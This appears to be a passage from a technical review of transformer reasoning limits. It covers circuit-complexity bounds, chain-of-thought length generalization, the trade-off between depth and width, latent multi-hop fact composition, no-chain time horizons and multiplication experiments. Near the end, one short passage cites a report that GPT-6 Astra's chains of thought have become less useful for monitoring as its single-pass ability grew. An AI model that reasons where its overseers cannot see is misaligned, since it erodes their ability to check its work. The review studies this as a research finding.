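The barrier theorem is that if a C-RASP program with a fixed set of tokens solves a yes-or-no problem by writing a chain, the problem is in TC0, however long the chain is. In the proof, Alice holds the input and Bob writes the chain. Bob needs only the values of the program's counts at the last few positions of the input. With N input tokens, each count takes about log₂ N bits, and the number of counts is fixed, so Alice's message has c·log₂ N bits for some constant c. There are therefore only N^c possible messages. A TC0 circuit can compute the counts with majority gates and then look up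 the message in a table with N^c rows. Each row contains the answer that Bob would eventually reach, so the length of his chain doesn't affect the size of the table.

The table may differ for each N without following any simple rule, so this version of TC0 is looser than the one defined at the start of this report. Most theorists expect NC1 to be larger than this looser version too. If it is, no C-RASP chain with a fixed set of tokens can solve the five-cup problem at every length. The chain described earlier solves it only because Merrill and Sabharwal's construction can look up swap number j, and C-RASP has no equivalent operation.

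For any problem outside TC0, there is therefore a function f such that the idealized learner fails at test length f(n) for infinitely many training lengths n.

### Signposts and records of changes

Kraus and colleagues identify two operations that cause the trouble. The first is copying a long list, which requires the model to keep its place. If the same swap occurs many times, the model can't tell from the swap's content which occurrence comes next. The second is finding the latest value. If a chain records several values for the same cup place, a model that searches for that place finds all of them and has to pick out the most recent.

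Their remedy for copying is to put a unique token, called a signpost, after each input symbol. The chain can then include the signpost for its current position. An extended language, C*-RASP, can test whether two signposts are equal or adjacent in a fixed order without memorizing any of them. The number of different signposts has to grow with the input length, so the set of tokens is no longer fixed.

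To avoid searching for the latest value, the chain records only changes, each with the old and the new value. In the four-swap example from the beginning of this report, the first place holds cup A, then C, then D. The chain records "A to C" and later "C to D". To find the current cup, the model counts how often each cup arrived, including at the start, and subtracts how often it left:

- A: 1 − 1 = 0
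- C: 1 − 1 = 0
- D: 1 − 0 = 1

Only the current cup has a balance of 1, and the order of the records doesn't matter. This turns a search into counting, which C*-RASP can do.

With both remedies, a C*-RASP program can simulate any one-tape Turing machine, using four chain tokens per machine step. The corresponding idealized learner then achieves length generalization on every computable task.

Kraus and colleagues tested the remedies on 25-million-parameter transformers, which they trained from scratch on problems up to length 30 and evaluated on problems up to length 60.

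| Task | Chain format | Result on longer problems |
|---|---|---|
| Parity | The parity after every bit | Fails |
| Parity | A new token only when the parity changes | Works up to twice the training length |
| Evaluating logical formulas | Signposts | Much better than without them |
| Tracking five objects | Signposts | Works up to 1.7 times the training length |
| Tracking five objects | Signposts and records of changes | Better still |

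Parity is in TC0, so the barrier theorem does not explain why the usual chain fails on it. The two parity chains contain equivalent information, but a model that writes the parity after every bit has to find bit i when it writes token i. How well a model generalizes can therefore depend on the format of its chain, even for an easy problem.

The results for five objects are less secure. With training problems up to length 50, only one run with both remedies generalized, and Kraus and colleagues suspect the models needed more training. The researchers also gave extra weight in training to the tokens that matter most, such as signposts, and reported the best three runs for each format. They chose those runs partly by their accuracy on longer problems, which someone with only short examples could not measure.

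Similar changes helped existing language models without further training. Kraus and colleagues showed five worked examples to three models, which had 7 to 70 billion parameters, and then gave them problems of length 10 to 30. Using ordinary numbers as signposts generally improved accuracy on logical formulas and on tracking five objects, and the gains were larger on longer problems.

### How closely the idealized learner resembles training

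Real training differs from the idealized learner in ways that affect both the barrier and the remedy. Real training data contain only a tiny sample of the possible chains of each length, and gradient descent doesn't search through all suitable transformers for the simplest one that makes no errors. The learner's preference for simplicity is a mathematical assumption, and nobody has proved that gradient descent has a similar bias. The best support for this idealized model of training is empirical. According to Kraus and colleagues, transformers tend to generalize to longer inputs on tasks that have a C-RASP program and to fail on tasks shown to have none.

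The barrier theorem also concerns unlimited length, so it does not predict failure at twice the training length. The test length f(n) at which the learner fails could be far greater. The experiments with 30 and 60 steps are consistent with the theory, but success at 60 steps would not have refuted it.

The positive theorem has a corresponding weakness, because it guarantees success only when the training examples are long enough. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) proves that no algorithm can compute the required length in general for transformers with two or more layers. A bound does exist for fixed-precision transformers, but it is exponential.

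The requirement of a growing set of tokens is easier to meet than it sounds. Kraus and colleagues note that a model with a context window of N tokens needs only N/2 signposts, since each signpost accompanies one input symbol. During training, they start the signposts at a random number so that even short problems give the model practice with high-numbered signposts. Deciding what counts as a "change of value" in an ordinary reasoning problem is harder, because nobody knows what the corresponding Turing machine would look like.

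### Training that provably finds chains

Two other results are about gradient methods rather than an idealized learner. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) gave the first proof that gradient descent can teach a transformer to solve an NC1-complete problem by using a chain of thought.

The tasks are lists such as "x₁ = g₁(x₀), x₂ = g₂(x₁)", where each g is an action that changes a state. The model has one layer and no positional encodings, and it is trained on correct chains with teacher forcing. In separate training stages, the feed-forward part first learns to apply an action on one-step problems, and attention then learns to find the right action on two-step problems.

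How far the model generalizes depends on the actions. Suppose each action turns a dial by some amount, so that exactly one action leads from any setting to any other. Training on chains of one and two steps is then enough for the model to generalize to chains of up to about d^c steps, where d is the number of different tokens and c is a constant between 0 and 1.

When the actions are rearrangements and the model tracks a single object, many actions have the same effect on that object. With five places, 24 of the 120 rearrangements move an object from place 1 to place 3. The model can therefore predict the right place while attending partly to the wrong line, so training does not focus its attention as sharply. Huang and colleagues prove that the model then generalizes only to a constant multiple of its training length. They extend this range by training the model on chains it generates for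 longer problems. Each round doubles the length, so about log d rounds reach length d, the maximum in their setting.

The barrier theorem does not contradict these results, because every variable in a list has a different name. The names mark positions in the list, and a longer list needs more of them.

Correct chains are not always available for training. Ran-Milo and colleagues study reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer. The task is again to find the right endpoint in a network of two separate paths, here with n points each. The model can solve it by writing down one point after another.

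They prove that success depends on the mix of starting points in the training problems. If a fixed share of them are within a constant number of steps of the end, a simplified one-layer transformer learns to follow the path in time that grows with n². If every starting point is at least a fixed fraction of n steps from the end, the model's behaviour barely changes for a time that grows exponentially with n. An untrained model that starts far from the end will probably jump between the paths along the way. It then reaches either end with equal probability, so slightly better steps hardly affect its reward.

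The proof assumes the model is already slightly biased towards moving forwards rather than backwards. It also simplifies the architecture and the training, and requires the starting points to lie either close to the end or far from it, with none in between. Experiments by Ran-Milo and colleagues suggest most of these simplifications are not essential.

They also trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an existing language model, on systems of equations with a reward for correct final answers. On problems at difficulty level 15, it scored 52.9% after training only at that level, 96.2% after training on levels 1 to 15, and 91.6% after training on levels 1 to 10. Training only on hard problems therefore worked less well than including easier ones, although training only on very easy problems also failed.

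This theorem is also compatible with the barrier. Every point has its own token, so a network with longer paths needs more tokens. The learned method extends to starting points farther from the end, but only in networks of the same size.

| Result | What the learner receives | Set of tokens | How far the learned method extends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kraus and colleagues, barrier | All correct chains up to length n | Fixed | To every length only for problems in TC0 |
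| Kraus and colleagues, remedy | The same, with signposts and records of changes | Grows with the input | To longer chains for any computable task |
| Huang and colleagues | Correct steps, then the model's own chains | Grows, with a new name for each step | Up to length d for rearrangements, with repeated self-training |
| Ran-Milo and colleagues | A reward for the final answer | Grows, with a token for each point | To all starting points in a network of the same size |

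### Which logical tasks gain from a written proof

A chain of thought can help a model generalize even when the model could express the answer without it. *On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that has learned only products of single digits, multiplication by 10 and addition. It has never seen 7 × 26, but it can break the problem into steps of kinds it has learned: 7 × 2 = 14, 14 × 10 = 140, 7 × 6 = 42 and 140 + 42 = 182. However, an error in one step can lead to the wrong question in the next.

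Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026), in *Boule or Baguette?*, measured this trade-off on a dataset of more than 23 million statements in propositional logic, the logic of AND, OR, NOT and "if … then". They fine-tuned existing language models from three families to decide whether such statements are true. Some models learned to write a formal proof before the verdict, and others learned to give the verdict immediately. The training statements had proofs up to the median length for their group, and the test statements had longer ones.

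| Group of statements | Variety | Length of proofs | Which models usually did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| All kinds | Highest | Generally shorter | Those that wrote proofs |
| Only "if … then" | High | Generally shorter | Those that wrote proofs |
| Does a statement occur in a list joined by OR? | Lowest | Generally longer | Those that answered directly |
| Pigeonhole problems | Low | Longest | Those that answered directly |

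Pigeonhole problems rely on the fact that if there are more pigeons than holes, some hole must contain at least two pigeons. On these problems, the models that answered directly led by as much as 50 percentage points, at 7 billion parameters. The same pattern appeared in all three families.

The chain hurt most where the proofs were longest, but this need not contradict circuit theory, because a problem can have a long proof without requiring many serial steps. Tong and colleagues measure depth by counting the stages of a fixed proof search, including its dead ends. Checking whether a statement occurs in a list needs no long computation, and the basic pigeonhole problem only requires comparing two numbers. The models that answered directly could use such shortcuts, whereas the others had been trained to write out the whole search.

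Many of the proof-writing models' failures on long problems came from never reaching a verdict, and these models generally made fewer outright mistakes than the models that answered directly. The Kempner Institute's *Boule or Baguette?* (2026), a summary for a wider audience, instead attributes the failures to long chains diluting the information needed for the answer. That explanation comes from a one-layer transformer on a simpler task, and Tong and colleagues acknowledge that it may not apply to the large models.

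Their models also learned from fixed formal proofs. A model trained by reinforcement learning can find a shorter route or answer directly when that works better, so the 50-point gap does not show that reasoning models in general should avoid long problems.

### Secure for expressivity, conditional for learning

If TC0 differs from NC1, some setting of a transformer's weights lets it solve problems outside TC0 by generating step by step, even if training has difficulty finding that setting.

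Whether training finds such weights depends on the supervision, the mix of easy and hard examples, the format of the chain and the supply of distinct tokens. A model that loses track of the cups on lists longer than those in its training may have learned a method that works only at short lengths, even though weights that work at every length exist. The existence of those weights is also no reason to expect a model trained on 30 swaps to track the cups through 3,000.

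## What more scale changes in a single pass

Larger models can solve longer problems in a single forward pass than smaller ones, even though the TC0 bound applies to both. More width, more depth and better training have different effects on serial problems like the five cups.

### Width is a poor substitute for depth

In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal consider models that get wider as the input length n grows. If the number of layers stays fixed, the width grows only as a fixed power of n, and a simple program can generate the weights, then everything the model computes in one pass is still in TC0. So unless TC0 equals NC1, a model with a fixed number of layers can solve the five-cup problem at every length only if its width grows faster than every fixed power of n.

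A wide layer can replace several sequential steps with one large lookup table, but the table grows exponentially with the number of steps. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) consider a model that processes T steps with √T layers, so each layer handles √T steps. Unless the model exploits the structure of the problem, its width has to grow like k^√T, where k is the number of possible moves. The five cups allow ten swaps, so a list of 100 swaps would take ten layers with about 10¹⁰ table rows each, and a list of 10,000 would take 100 layers with 10¹⁰⁰ rows each.

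Extra layers achieve much more, because a model can merge neighbouring swaps and each round of merging halves the number of rearrangements that remain. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that

4·⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5

layers are enough to recognize any regular language on inputs of up to n symbols, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. For the cups, such a model can decide, for example, whether cup A ends in the fifth place. They also give a looped version, which repeats a block of eight layers once per round and then runs nine more.

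| Swaps | Rounds of merging | Layers, each with its own weights | Layers run in the looped version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7 | 33 | 65 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 45 | 89 |
| 1,000,000 | 20 | 85 | 169 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 30 | 125 | 249 |

The looped version takes more layers per round because the same weights must compute which positions to merge in every round, which requires dividing position numbers with remainder. If each layer has its own weights, the round number can be built into them. But a single looped model works at every input length, as long as the number of loops grows with that length. Liu and colleagues had already proved that logarithmic depth is enough, but their construction needed different weights for each length and a less standard architecture.

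The formula also gives a length that a model of fixed depth can handle. With suitable weights, 32 layers are enough for 64 swaps and 80 layers for 262,144. (The paper's introduction gives 107 and 440,000, because it leaves out the rounding.)

Logarithmic depth is also enough to decide whether a route connects two towns on a map of one-way roads. The model first marks every pair of towns joined by a direct road. It then combines routes. If a route of at most four roads leads from town A to town B, and another leads from B to C, then a route of at most eight roads leads from A to C. Each round doubles the maximum length of the routes the model can find, so a map of n towns requires 2·⌈log₂ n⌉ + 18 layers, or 32 layers for 100 towns. The construction also needs n³ filler tokens, one for each combination of start, stopover and destination, which is a million for 100 towns. In theory, 80 layers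 are enough for two billion towns, but only with about 10²⁸ filler tokens. The construction also uses some attention heads that attend to both earlier and later tokens, which current language models don't have.

### Where merging stops working

Merging is efficient for the cups because a block of swaps, however long, has one of only 120 possible effects. The model can compute the effect of the second half of the list without first computing where the cups are after the first half.

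Most computer programs don't have such short summaries. If a program has 50 bits of memory, the effect of a block of steps can depend on which of 2⁵⁰ states the memory was in at the start, so a complete summary of the block could be a table with about 10¹⁵ rows. The model could avoid the table by computing the actual state first, but then it would have to finish the first half of the steps before starting the second.

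This obstacle is most serious for P-complete problems, the hardest in P, such as finding the output of a given circuit or checking whether a set of simple if-then rules is consistent. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that transformers whose depth grows as log n, or even as a fixed power of log n, cannot solve these problems unless P equals NC. NC is the class of problems that polynomial-size circuits can solve with depth growing as a power of log n. Most theorists think it is smaller than P, but nobody has proved it. A chain of thought of polynomial length can solve every problem in P, so a modest increase in depth can replace a chain for the cups but probably not for P-complete problems.

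A long list of matrices can be multiplied by merging neighbours, because the product of two matrices is again a matrix. The theorem covers matrices from a fixed finite set. If the entries can be any whole numbers, they may become so large that a single multiplication is hard, and Merrill and Sabharwal leave open whether logarithmic depth is enough.

### What trained models do with extra layers

Merrill and Sabharwal also trained ordinary transformers on 100 million lists of even rearrangements of five objects, with up to 1,024 steps. One series of models had vectors of length 512 and between 6 and 24 layers. The other had six layers and vectors of length 128 to 1,024. For the best run at each size, they recorded n*, the last position in the list at which the model was right at least 95% of the time. The results closely fit two formulas:

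layers = 4.8·log₂ n* − 15.8 (at a width of 512)

n* = 7.2·log₂(width) − 41.7 (with six layers)

Adding about five layers therefore doubled the length that a model could follow, whereas doubling the width added only about seven steps. According to the formulas, a model would need 32 layers or a width of about 2¹⁴⁵ to reach 1,000 steps. The width estimate extrapolates far beyond the data, but it shows how inefficient adding width is.

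The formulas describe only one training setup. For eight layers, the first formula gives about 30 steps, but the eight-layer models that He and colleagues trained on a similar task followed about 110. With 24 layers, the construction in the proof guarantees only 16 steps, while the fit to the trained models gives more than 300, so a layer can probably combine more than two rearrangements at a time.

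Liu and colleagues studied a wider range of problems. They call a method a shortcut if it simulates a finite-memory machine with far fewer layers than the machine takes steps. Every such machine has a shortcut whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input length, and many have one whose depth does not depend on input length. The proof uses a theorem by Kenneth Krohn and John Rhodes, which breaks a machine into simple components, much as a whole number breaks into primes. If the machine contains nothing like the five-cup problem, all the components are counters that start again after reaching a fixed number and memory cells that can be overwritten. A single transformer layer can simulate either kind. If the machine contains something like the five-cup problem, a constant-depth shortcut exists only if TC0 equals NC1.

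They then trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers to simulate 19 machines on random inputs of 100 steps. For every machine, including the five-object one, there was some depth at which the best of 20 runs was more than 99% accurate on new inputs of the same kind. Harder machines needed more layers. Training was unstable, and some runs got worse as it continued.

The learned shortcuts were also fragile. When Liu and colleagues changed the proportion of 1s in the parity task, accuracy fell, probably because the models counted the 1s and had learned whether a count was even only for counts that were common in training. A string of 100 random bits almost never contains 80 ones, so such a model would have had little chance to learn that 80 is even. Accuracy also dropped sharply on inputs longer than those used in training. Neither problem affected an older, recurrent type of network or transformers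 trained to write a chain of thought and attend mainly to recent tokens. A deeper model can therefore do very well at the lengths it trained on while using a method that fails at other lengths.

### Combining facts without writing anything

Large language models face a simpler serial task when they have to combine facts from memory. To answer "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?", a model must recall that Tesla died at 86 and then that element 86 is radon. Researchers call each step a hop.

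Two hops need very little depth, but in a single pass they have to happen in the right order. If the model finds the number 86 in layer 40, only the layers above can use it to look up the element, so weights that store the second fact cannot help if they are in layer 30. Writing out "86" would solve this, because the number would enter the next pass at the bottom layer.

Early language models were bad at composing facts without a chain of thought, and in January 2023 the researcher Leo Gao predicted that future models would continue to struggle with it. One test was whether, by 2026, they could add the atomic number of uranium to the age at which Euler died.

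Measuring the ability is difficult because a model may have seen both facts together in training. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes an experiment that avoids this problem by fine-tuning several models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts and then asking questions that combine them. The models failed to combine two invented facts but could succeed when one of them was real. Their architecture was the same in both cases, so the failure seems to depend on how they had learned the facts.

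In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Ryan Greenblatt went back to testing with real facts, using newer models. The questions link facts that rarely occur together, such as an element's atomic number and the state that joined the United States in that position. Always guessing the most common answer would be right less than 5% of the time. In the table, the results for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro are with filler tokens, and the numbers in brackets are without them.

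| Model | Two hops correct | Three hops correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% (17%) | 7% (5%) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% (46%) | 34% (18%) |

On four-hop questions, every model scored at or near chance. The Gemini results are less certain than the others because users cannot switch off that model's reasoning. Greenblatt counted any response returned with reasoning as wrong, and estimated a little under a 10% chance that undisclosed reasoning had significantly inflated the results.

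Missing knowledge does not explain the errors. Claude Opus 4.5 answered 99.7% of the single hops correctly, and 96.8% of the full questions when it could reason in writing. Without written reasoning, it did worse on the full questions than the older Opus 4.

Opus 4.5 has enough layers for at least four dependent lookups, so a shortage of layers is not a good explanation either. Greenblatt also gave the model tables in the prompt with all the facts needed for each hop. When the prompt repeated the problem and the tables, the model was always right on two and three hops and right more than 75% of the time on four. The model did badly when it had to retrieve stored facts one after another. Models were also better at adding several recalled numbers, where the recalls can happen in parallel, than at the same number of dependent hops.

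By the end of 2025, Gao's prediction had failed. Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro gave the right sum for uranium and Euler in all 128 attempts. In a harder question, the models had to name the element whose atomic number is Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube (lead). Gemini 3 Pro got this right 80% of the time with filler and 20% without, while Opus 4.5 was wrong every time. On similar questions with other facts, Gemini 3 Pro scored 36% and Opus 4.5 scored 7%.

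### No-chain time horizons

A broader measure, the no-chain time horizon, compares models with people. It is how long a person needs for tasks that a model solves half the time without writing any reasoning. In December 2025 Greenblatt estimated it at about 3.5 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 on mathematics problems. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by Ward, Gould and Woodruff, describes a larger study, published in June 2026 as *Think Fast*. The study covers 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, and 43 benchmarks in areas such as mathematics, coding, general knowledge and software tool use.

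The researchers wrote prompts for each benchmark that told the model to answer immediately, and restricted its output format so that it could not write reasoning tokens first. They used existing data on human solving times for some benchmarks and ran small trials for others, in which people could use a calculator, pencil and paper. Claude Opus 4.7 estimated the remaining times from examples of human ones. As a second measure of difficulty, the researchers had OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini try each question eight times and took the smallest number of reasoning tokens in a successful attempt. They dropped questions that o3-mini never solved.

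They then fitted a curve to each model's results, which has the form

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b).

Here t is the time a human takes, and b is how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is h, the value of t at which the success rate is one half.

| Measure | GPT-5.5 | Doubling time (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Human time | About 3 minutes | 373 days (167 to 691) |
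| Reasoning tokens that o3-mini needs | About 1,500 | 437 days (341 to 571) |

For comparison, Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 182 days for software tasks that models carry out as agents, with written reasoning. Ward and colleagues say that this trend and the trend without written reasoning separate after GPT-4, because most gains since then have come from written reasoning. Their explanation is plausible, but the measured difference in speed is only moderate evidence for it, because the interval for the trend without written reasoning includes 182 days and the two studies use different tasks.

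The models may be remembering answers instead of working them out. Ward and colleagues accept that some of their benchmarks test factual recall, but argue that many others depend heavily on reasoning, so the overall number is a good but imperfect measure of reasoning. The trend is also similar across subject areas, with doubling times of 246 to 387 days. On the other hand, their method may underestimate the models, because reasoning models do not usually answer at once.

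GPT-6 Astra soon far exceeded the trend, which projected a horizon of about 7 minutes by 2028. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, based on tests from September 2026, puts its horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks, leaving few hard tasks for fitting the curve. Fitting only the short-answer benchmarks gave 2.5 hours. The researchers lowered this to 19 minutes by adding ten hypothetical benchmarks, with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, and assuming that Astra would fail them all. Leaving out the benchmarks that were too easy gave 9 minutes. The UK AI Security Institute's estimate for mathematics alone was 30 minutes.

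The scores on individual benchmarks don't depend on these assumptions, and they show large but uneven gains.

| Task, answered without a chain | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Following a series of lookups | 63% | 100% |
| Causal reasoning | 44% | 100% |
| ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual pattern puzzles | 28% | 92% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| Crosswords | 14% | 24% |
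| KenKen, a number puzzle | 3% | 15% |

Astra made no mistakes even on series of ten lookups. Its system prompt differed from the one given to the earlier models and helped it answer without reasoning, so part of its lead may come from the prompt. On the fit that gives a 19-minute horizon, Astra is 80% reliable only on tasks that take a person about 90 seconds.

Astra runs some of its layers more than once, so greater depth could have contributed to the jump. *astra is hard to monitor* reports OpenAI's view that the model's chains of thought have become less useful for monitoring because the model is more capable, not because it repeats layers. That view doesn't establish how much the extra depth adds to what Astra can do in one pass.

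### Why the bound and the trend are compatible

Let N be the length of the longest list of swaps that a given model can always follow correctly in one pass. If TC0 differs from NC1, N is finite for every model with a fixed number of layers. The theorem does not give the size of N, and each new model can have a larger N.

Greater depth raises the largest possible N. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction guarantees that suitable weights exist for up to 262,144 swaps with 80 layers, and for up to about 275 billion with 160.

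Better training can raise N without extra layers, because current models often perform far below what their depth allows. Qwen3-32B has 64 layers, in theory enough for 16,384 rearrangements, but without a chain it failed on four rotations in experiments by He and colleagues.

The growth of no-chain time horizons is therefore not evidence against the bound, and we can't use the bound to predict when that growth will stop. The gain from extra layers also depends on the task. Doubling the number of layers roughly squares the number of swaps a model can merge, but only doubles the number of steps it can do when each step needs its own layer.

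## What fine-tuning shows about a failure

Researchers often fine-tune a model to test whether a failure reflects a limit of the model. A model that fails when prompted may have the ability but not use it, or may have seen too few examples of the task in training. If it still fails after training on many examples, people tend to suspect the architecture. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) found that prompted models did badly on multiplication, logic puzzles and an optimization problem. They then fine-tuned GPT-3 in case it had only lacked task-specific data, and concluded from the remaining failures that producing text one token at a time "presents a fundamental challenge".

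A successful fine-tune is easier to interpret than a failed one. Fine-tuning usually changes only the weights, so success shows that suitable weights exist, at least for the lengths tested, but not that the model had the ability beforehand. Mohsenvand (2026), in *Sketchpad*, trained a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, to do single steps of pencil-and-paper arithmetic. Before training, the model got 12 of the 2,446 possible steps right, and eight solved examples in the prompt helped only a little. After training, which adjusted about ten million added weights, it got all of them right. The training probably taught the model this ability rather than uncovering one it already had.

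A failed fine-tune is direct evidence only about whether the model can learn the task, because a different dataset, text format, objective, optimizer setting or random starting point might have worked. It is evidence of an architectural limit only if the training procedure would probably have found suitable weights had they existed.

### Why multiplication is a good test case

Multiplication of long numbers is in TC0, so the circuit bound does not rule out a transformer doing it in one forward pass. It is still hard to learn because the middle digits of the product depend on many digits of both factors.

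Number the digits of each factor from the right, starting at 0, and call them aᵢ and bⱼ. For each place k of the product:

- add up all the products aᵢ × bⱼ with i + j = k
- add the carry from place k − 1 to get a running sum
- write down the last digit of the running sum and carry the rest

For 12 × 34, the sums before carrying are 2 × 4 = 8 in the ones place, 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10 in the tens place and 1 × 3 = 3 in the hundreds place. The 10 leaves a 0 in the tens place and carries 1 to the hundreds place, so the product is 408. When multiplying two four-digit numbers, the fourth digit from the right depends on four digit products directly and on six more through the carries.

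### GPT-3 beyond its training range

When Dziri and colleagues prompted GPT-4 in 2023 to multiply two three-digit numbers, it was right 59% of the time. They also fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication question-answer pairs, covering sizes up to 3 × 3 and 4 × 2 digits. It became almost perfect on new problems of these sizes, but its accuracy dropped sharply on larger ones. Another version, fine-tuned on worked solutions to problems of up to 3 × 2 digits, was also nearly perfect within that range but failed entirely beyond it. Training for much longer, which cost $50,000 for the question-answer pairs and $40,000 for the worked solutions, made no difference.

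These are failures of length generalization, since the training data contained no larger problems. They are evidence about what models learn in training, not about what the architecture can express. Dziri and colleagues note that all their tasks belong to a class that transformers can express. GPT-3's success within the training range also shows that an architectural limit did not cause the earlier failures of prompted models on three-digit numbers.

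Cost kept the experiment from going much further. Dziri and colleagues estimated that fine-tuning GPT-3 on all products of up to 5 × 5 digits would cost $12 million, or $700 million with worked solutions. They trained a smaller model, GPT2-XL, from scratch on 90 million problems of up to 4 × 4 digits, and it failed even on 3 × 3 problems. But a much smaller transformer soon succeeded on longer numbers. This is evidence against a limit of the architecture, which a failure within the training range would otherwise suggest.

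### The same model with a different format

In *Positional Description Matters for Transformers Arithmetic*, Shen, Bubeck and colleagues (2023) trained models with the design of GPT-2 Small (12 layers, 124 million parameters) to multiply numbers of up to five digits without written steps. Each model started from random weights and trained on 300,000 problems. The researchers varied only how they wrote the numbers.

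| Format | How 73866 × 1001 appears | Accuracy on 5 × 5 digits |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 73866 × 1001 = 73939866 | 1% |
| Product reversed | 73866 × 1001 = 66893937 | 2% |
| Padded with zeros | 73866 × 01001 = 0073939866 | 59% |
| Padded and reversed | 73866 × 01001 = 6689393700 | 100% |

Padding puts each digit in the same position in every problem. Reversing the product lets the model start with the last digit, which needs no carry. Memorization cannot explain the result, because the training set contained fewer than one in 500,000 of the possible 5 × 5 problems. With both changes and training on longer numbers, a model of the same size was at least 99% accurate on problems up to 12 × 12 digits and 84% accurate at 15 × 15.

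Results from the basic format alone would have suggested that this transformer cannot multiply five-digit numbers, but there were weights with which it could. The experiment shows that the model could do this without generating any tokens for intermediate results. It does not strictly test a single forward pass, because the model still used one pass for each digit of the answer.

### Removing the written steps gradually

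Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, trained GPT-2 Small another way. They first taught it to write out all the steps of a multiplication, then removed the first eight remaining tokens of those steps in each round of training, until only the question and the answer were left.

| Digits | Trained only on answers | Steps removed gradually | Tokens in the original chain |
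|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 29% | 100% | 46 |
| 5 × 5 | 1% | 95% | 74 |
| 7 × 7 | 0% | 95% | 148 |
| 9 × 9 | 0% | 99% | 246 |

The 12-layer model learned to answer without writing a chain of 246 tokens. A written solution can therefore have far more steps than the task requires in sequence. An earlier method, from *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023), trained a model to reproduce the internal states of another model that wrote out its steps. It raised GPT-2 Medium's accuracy at multiplying two 5-digit numbers from 2% to 96%.

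Gradual removal did not work reliably. Of two 9 × 9 runs that differed only in the random seed, one solved the task and the other failed. On 7 × 7 digits, training failed when the researchers removed 16 tokens per round instead of eight. A team that had tried only one of the failed runs could have wrongly concluded that the model could not learn the task.

At 11 × 11 digits, the method could not remove the whole chain, which Deng and colleagues attribute to limited model capacity. But Shen and colleagues trained a model with essentially the same architecture to solve 11 × 11 problems almost perfectly, using padded numbers and reversed products, so the training also contributed to the failure.

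### Why ordinary training gets stuck

In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer from scratch on 80,800 products of four-digit numbers. The model had only two layers, with four attention heads per layer. Ordinary training left it at about 1% accuracy, even on the problems it had trained on. Neither more training nor a 12-layer model helped. When they included written steps in the training and gradually removed them, as Deng and colleagues had done, the two-layer model reached 100% accuracy.

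In the successful model, each first-layer attention head reads two digits at a time and stores information about their product at some position in the text. The second layer then collects the products it needs for the next digit of the answer. The model trained in the ordinary way quickly learned the first two digits of the answer and the last one, and later the third, but never the other four. Its weights had reached a local optimum, where small changes no longer helped even though much better weights existed.

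To test this explanation, Bai and colleagues added a second objective to ordinary training. The model still had to predict the next digit, but a simple linear formula also had to be able to recover the running sum from the output of two second-layer attention heads. The quantity that training minimized was

error on the next digit + λ × squared error on the running sum,

where λ sets the weight of the second part. The two-layer model then reached 99%, although its training data contained no written steps. The formula for the running sum plays no part in producing the answer, so the improvement came from different weights in the same architecture.

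The two-layer transformer could store and retrieve intermediate information, although UChicago News' *Why can't powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?* attributes the original failure to the lack of "an architecture that can store and retrieve intermediate information". Before the repair, the failure could easily have been mistaken for an architectural limit, because the model could not fit its training data and a deeper model did no better.

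In October 2026, Satariyan, Cousin and Biau reported a simpler repair in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*. They trained six-layer transformers with 4.8 million parameters on a million products of numbers with up to four digits. With spaces between the digits, three runs reached accuracies of 89%, 80% and 78%. The only run without spaces reached 1%. The model used the space before each answer digit to work out the carry. The researchers think the spaces help because those positions don't also have to represent a digit, but they have not ruled out that extra positions alone would help, as filler tokens do in other experiments.

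Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, argues that the connections between distant digits arise from giving a network the numbers as a line of text to process in a few steps, not from multiplication itself. Wei arranged the products of single bits on a grid and trained a network with 321 parameters to update each cell from its neighbours. After training on numbers of two to six bits, it was correct in every test up to 4,096 bits, using about one step per bit. Transformers with about 6,600 parameters learned the individual steps perfectly but failed to repeat them on larger grids. This shows that a network can learn a general method more easily when its structure matches the task. The experiment tested only the weights that training found, so other transformer weights might still work.

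Commercial models also improved quickly when they could write out their reasoning. In AIhub's *Why ChatGPT struggles with math* (2024), Yuntian Deng says that GPT-4o struggled with four-digit multiplication, while OpenAI's reasoning model o1 struggled mainly beyond nine digits. In October 2026, Mohsenvand tested ten models on multiplying numbers with 2 to 20 digits, allowing up to 32,768 output tokens per problem. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon made no mistakes.

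### The reversal curse

A model that learns "Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*" may be unable to name the director of *A Journey Through Time*. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named this problem in *The Reversal Curse*. They fine-tuned models on invented facts about fictitious people, so that the models could not already have learned the reverse statements elsewhere. According to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), the fine-tuned model, when prompted with a person's description, was no more likely to produce the right name than a random one.

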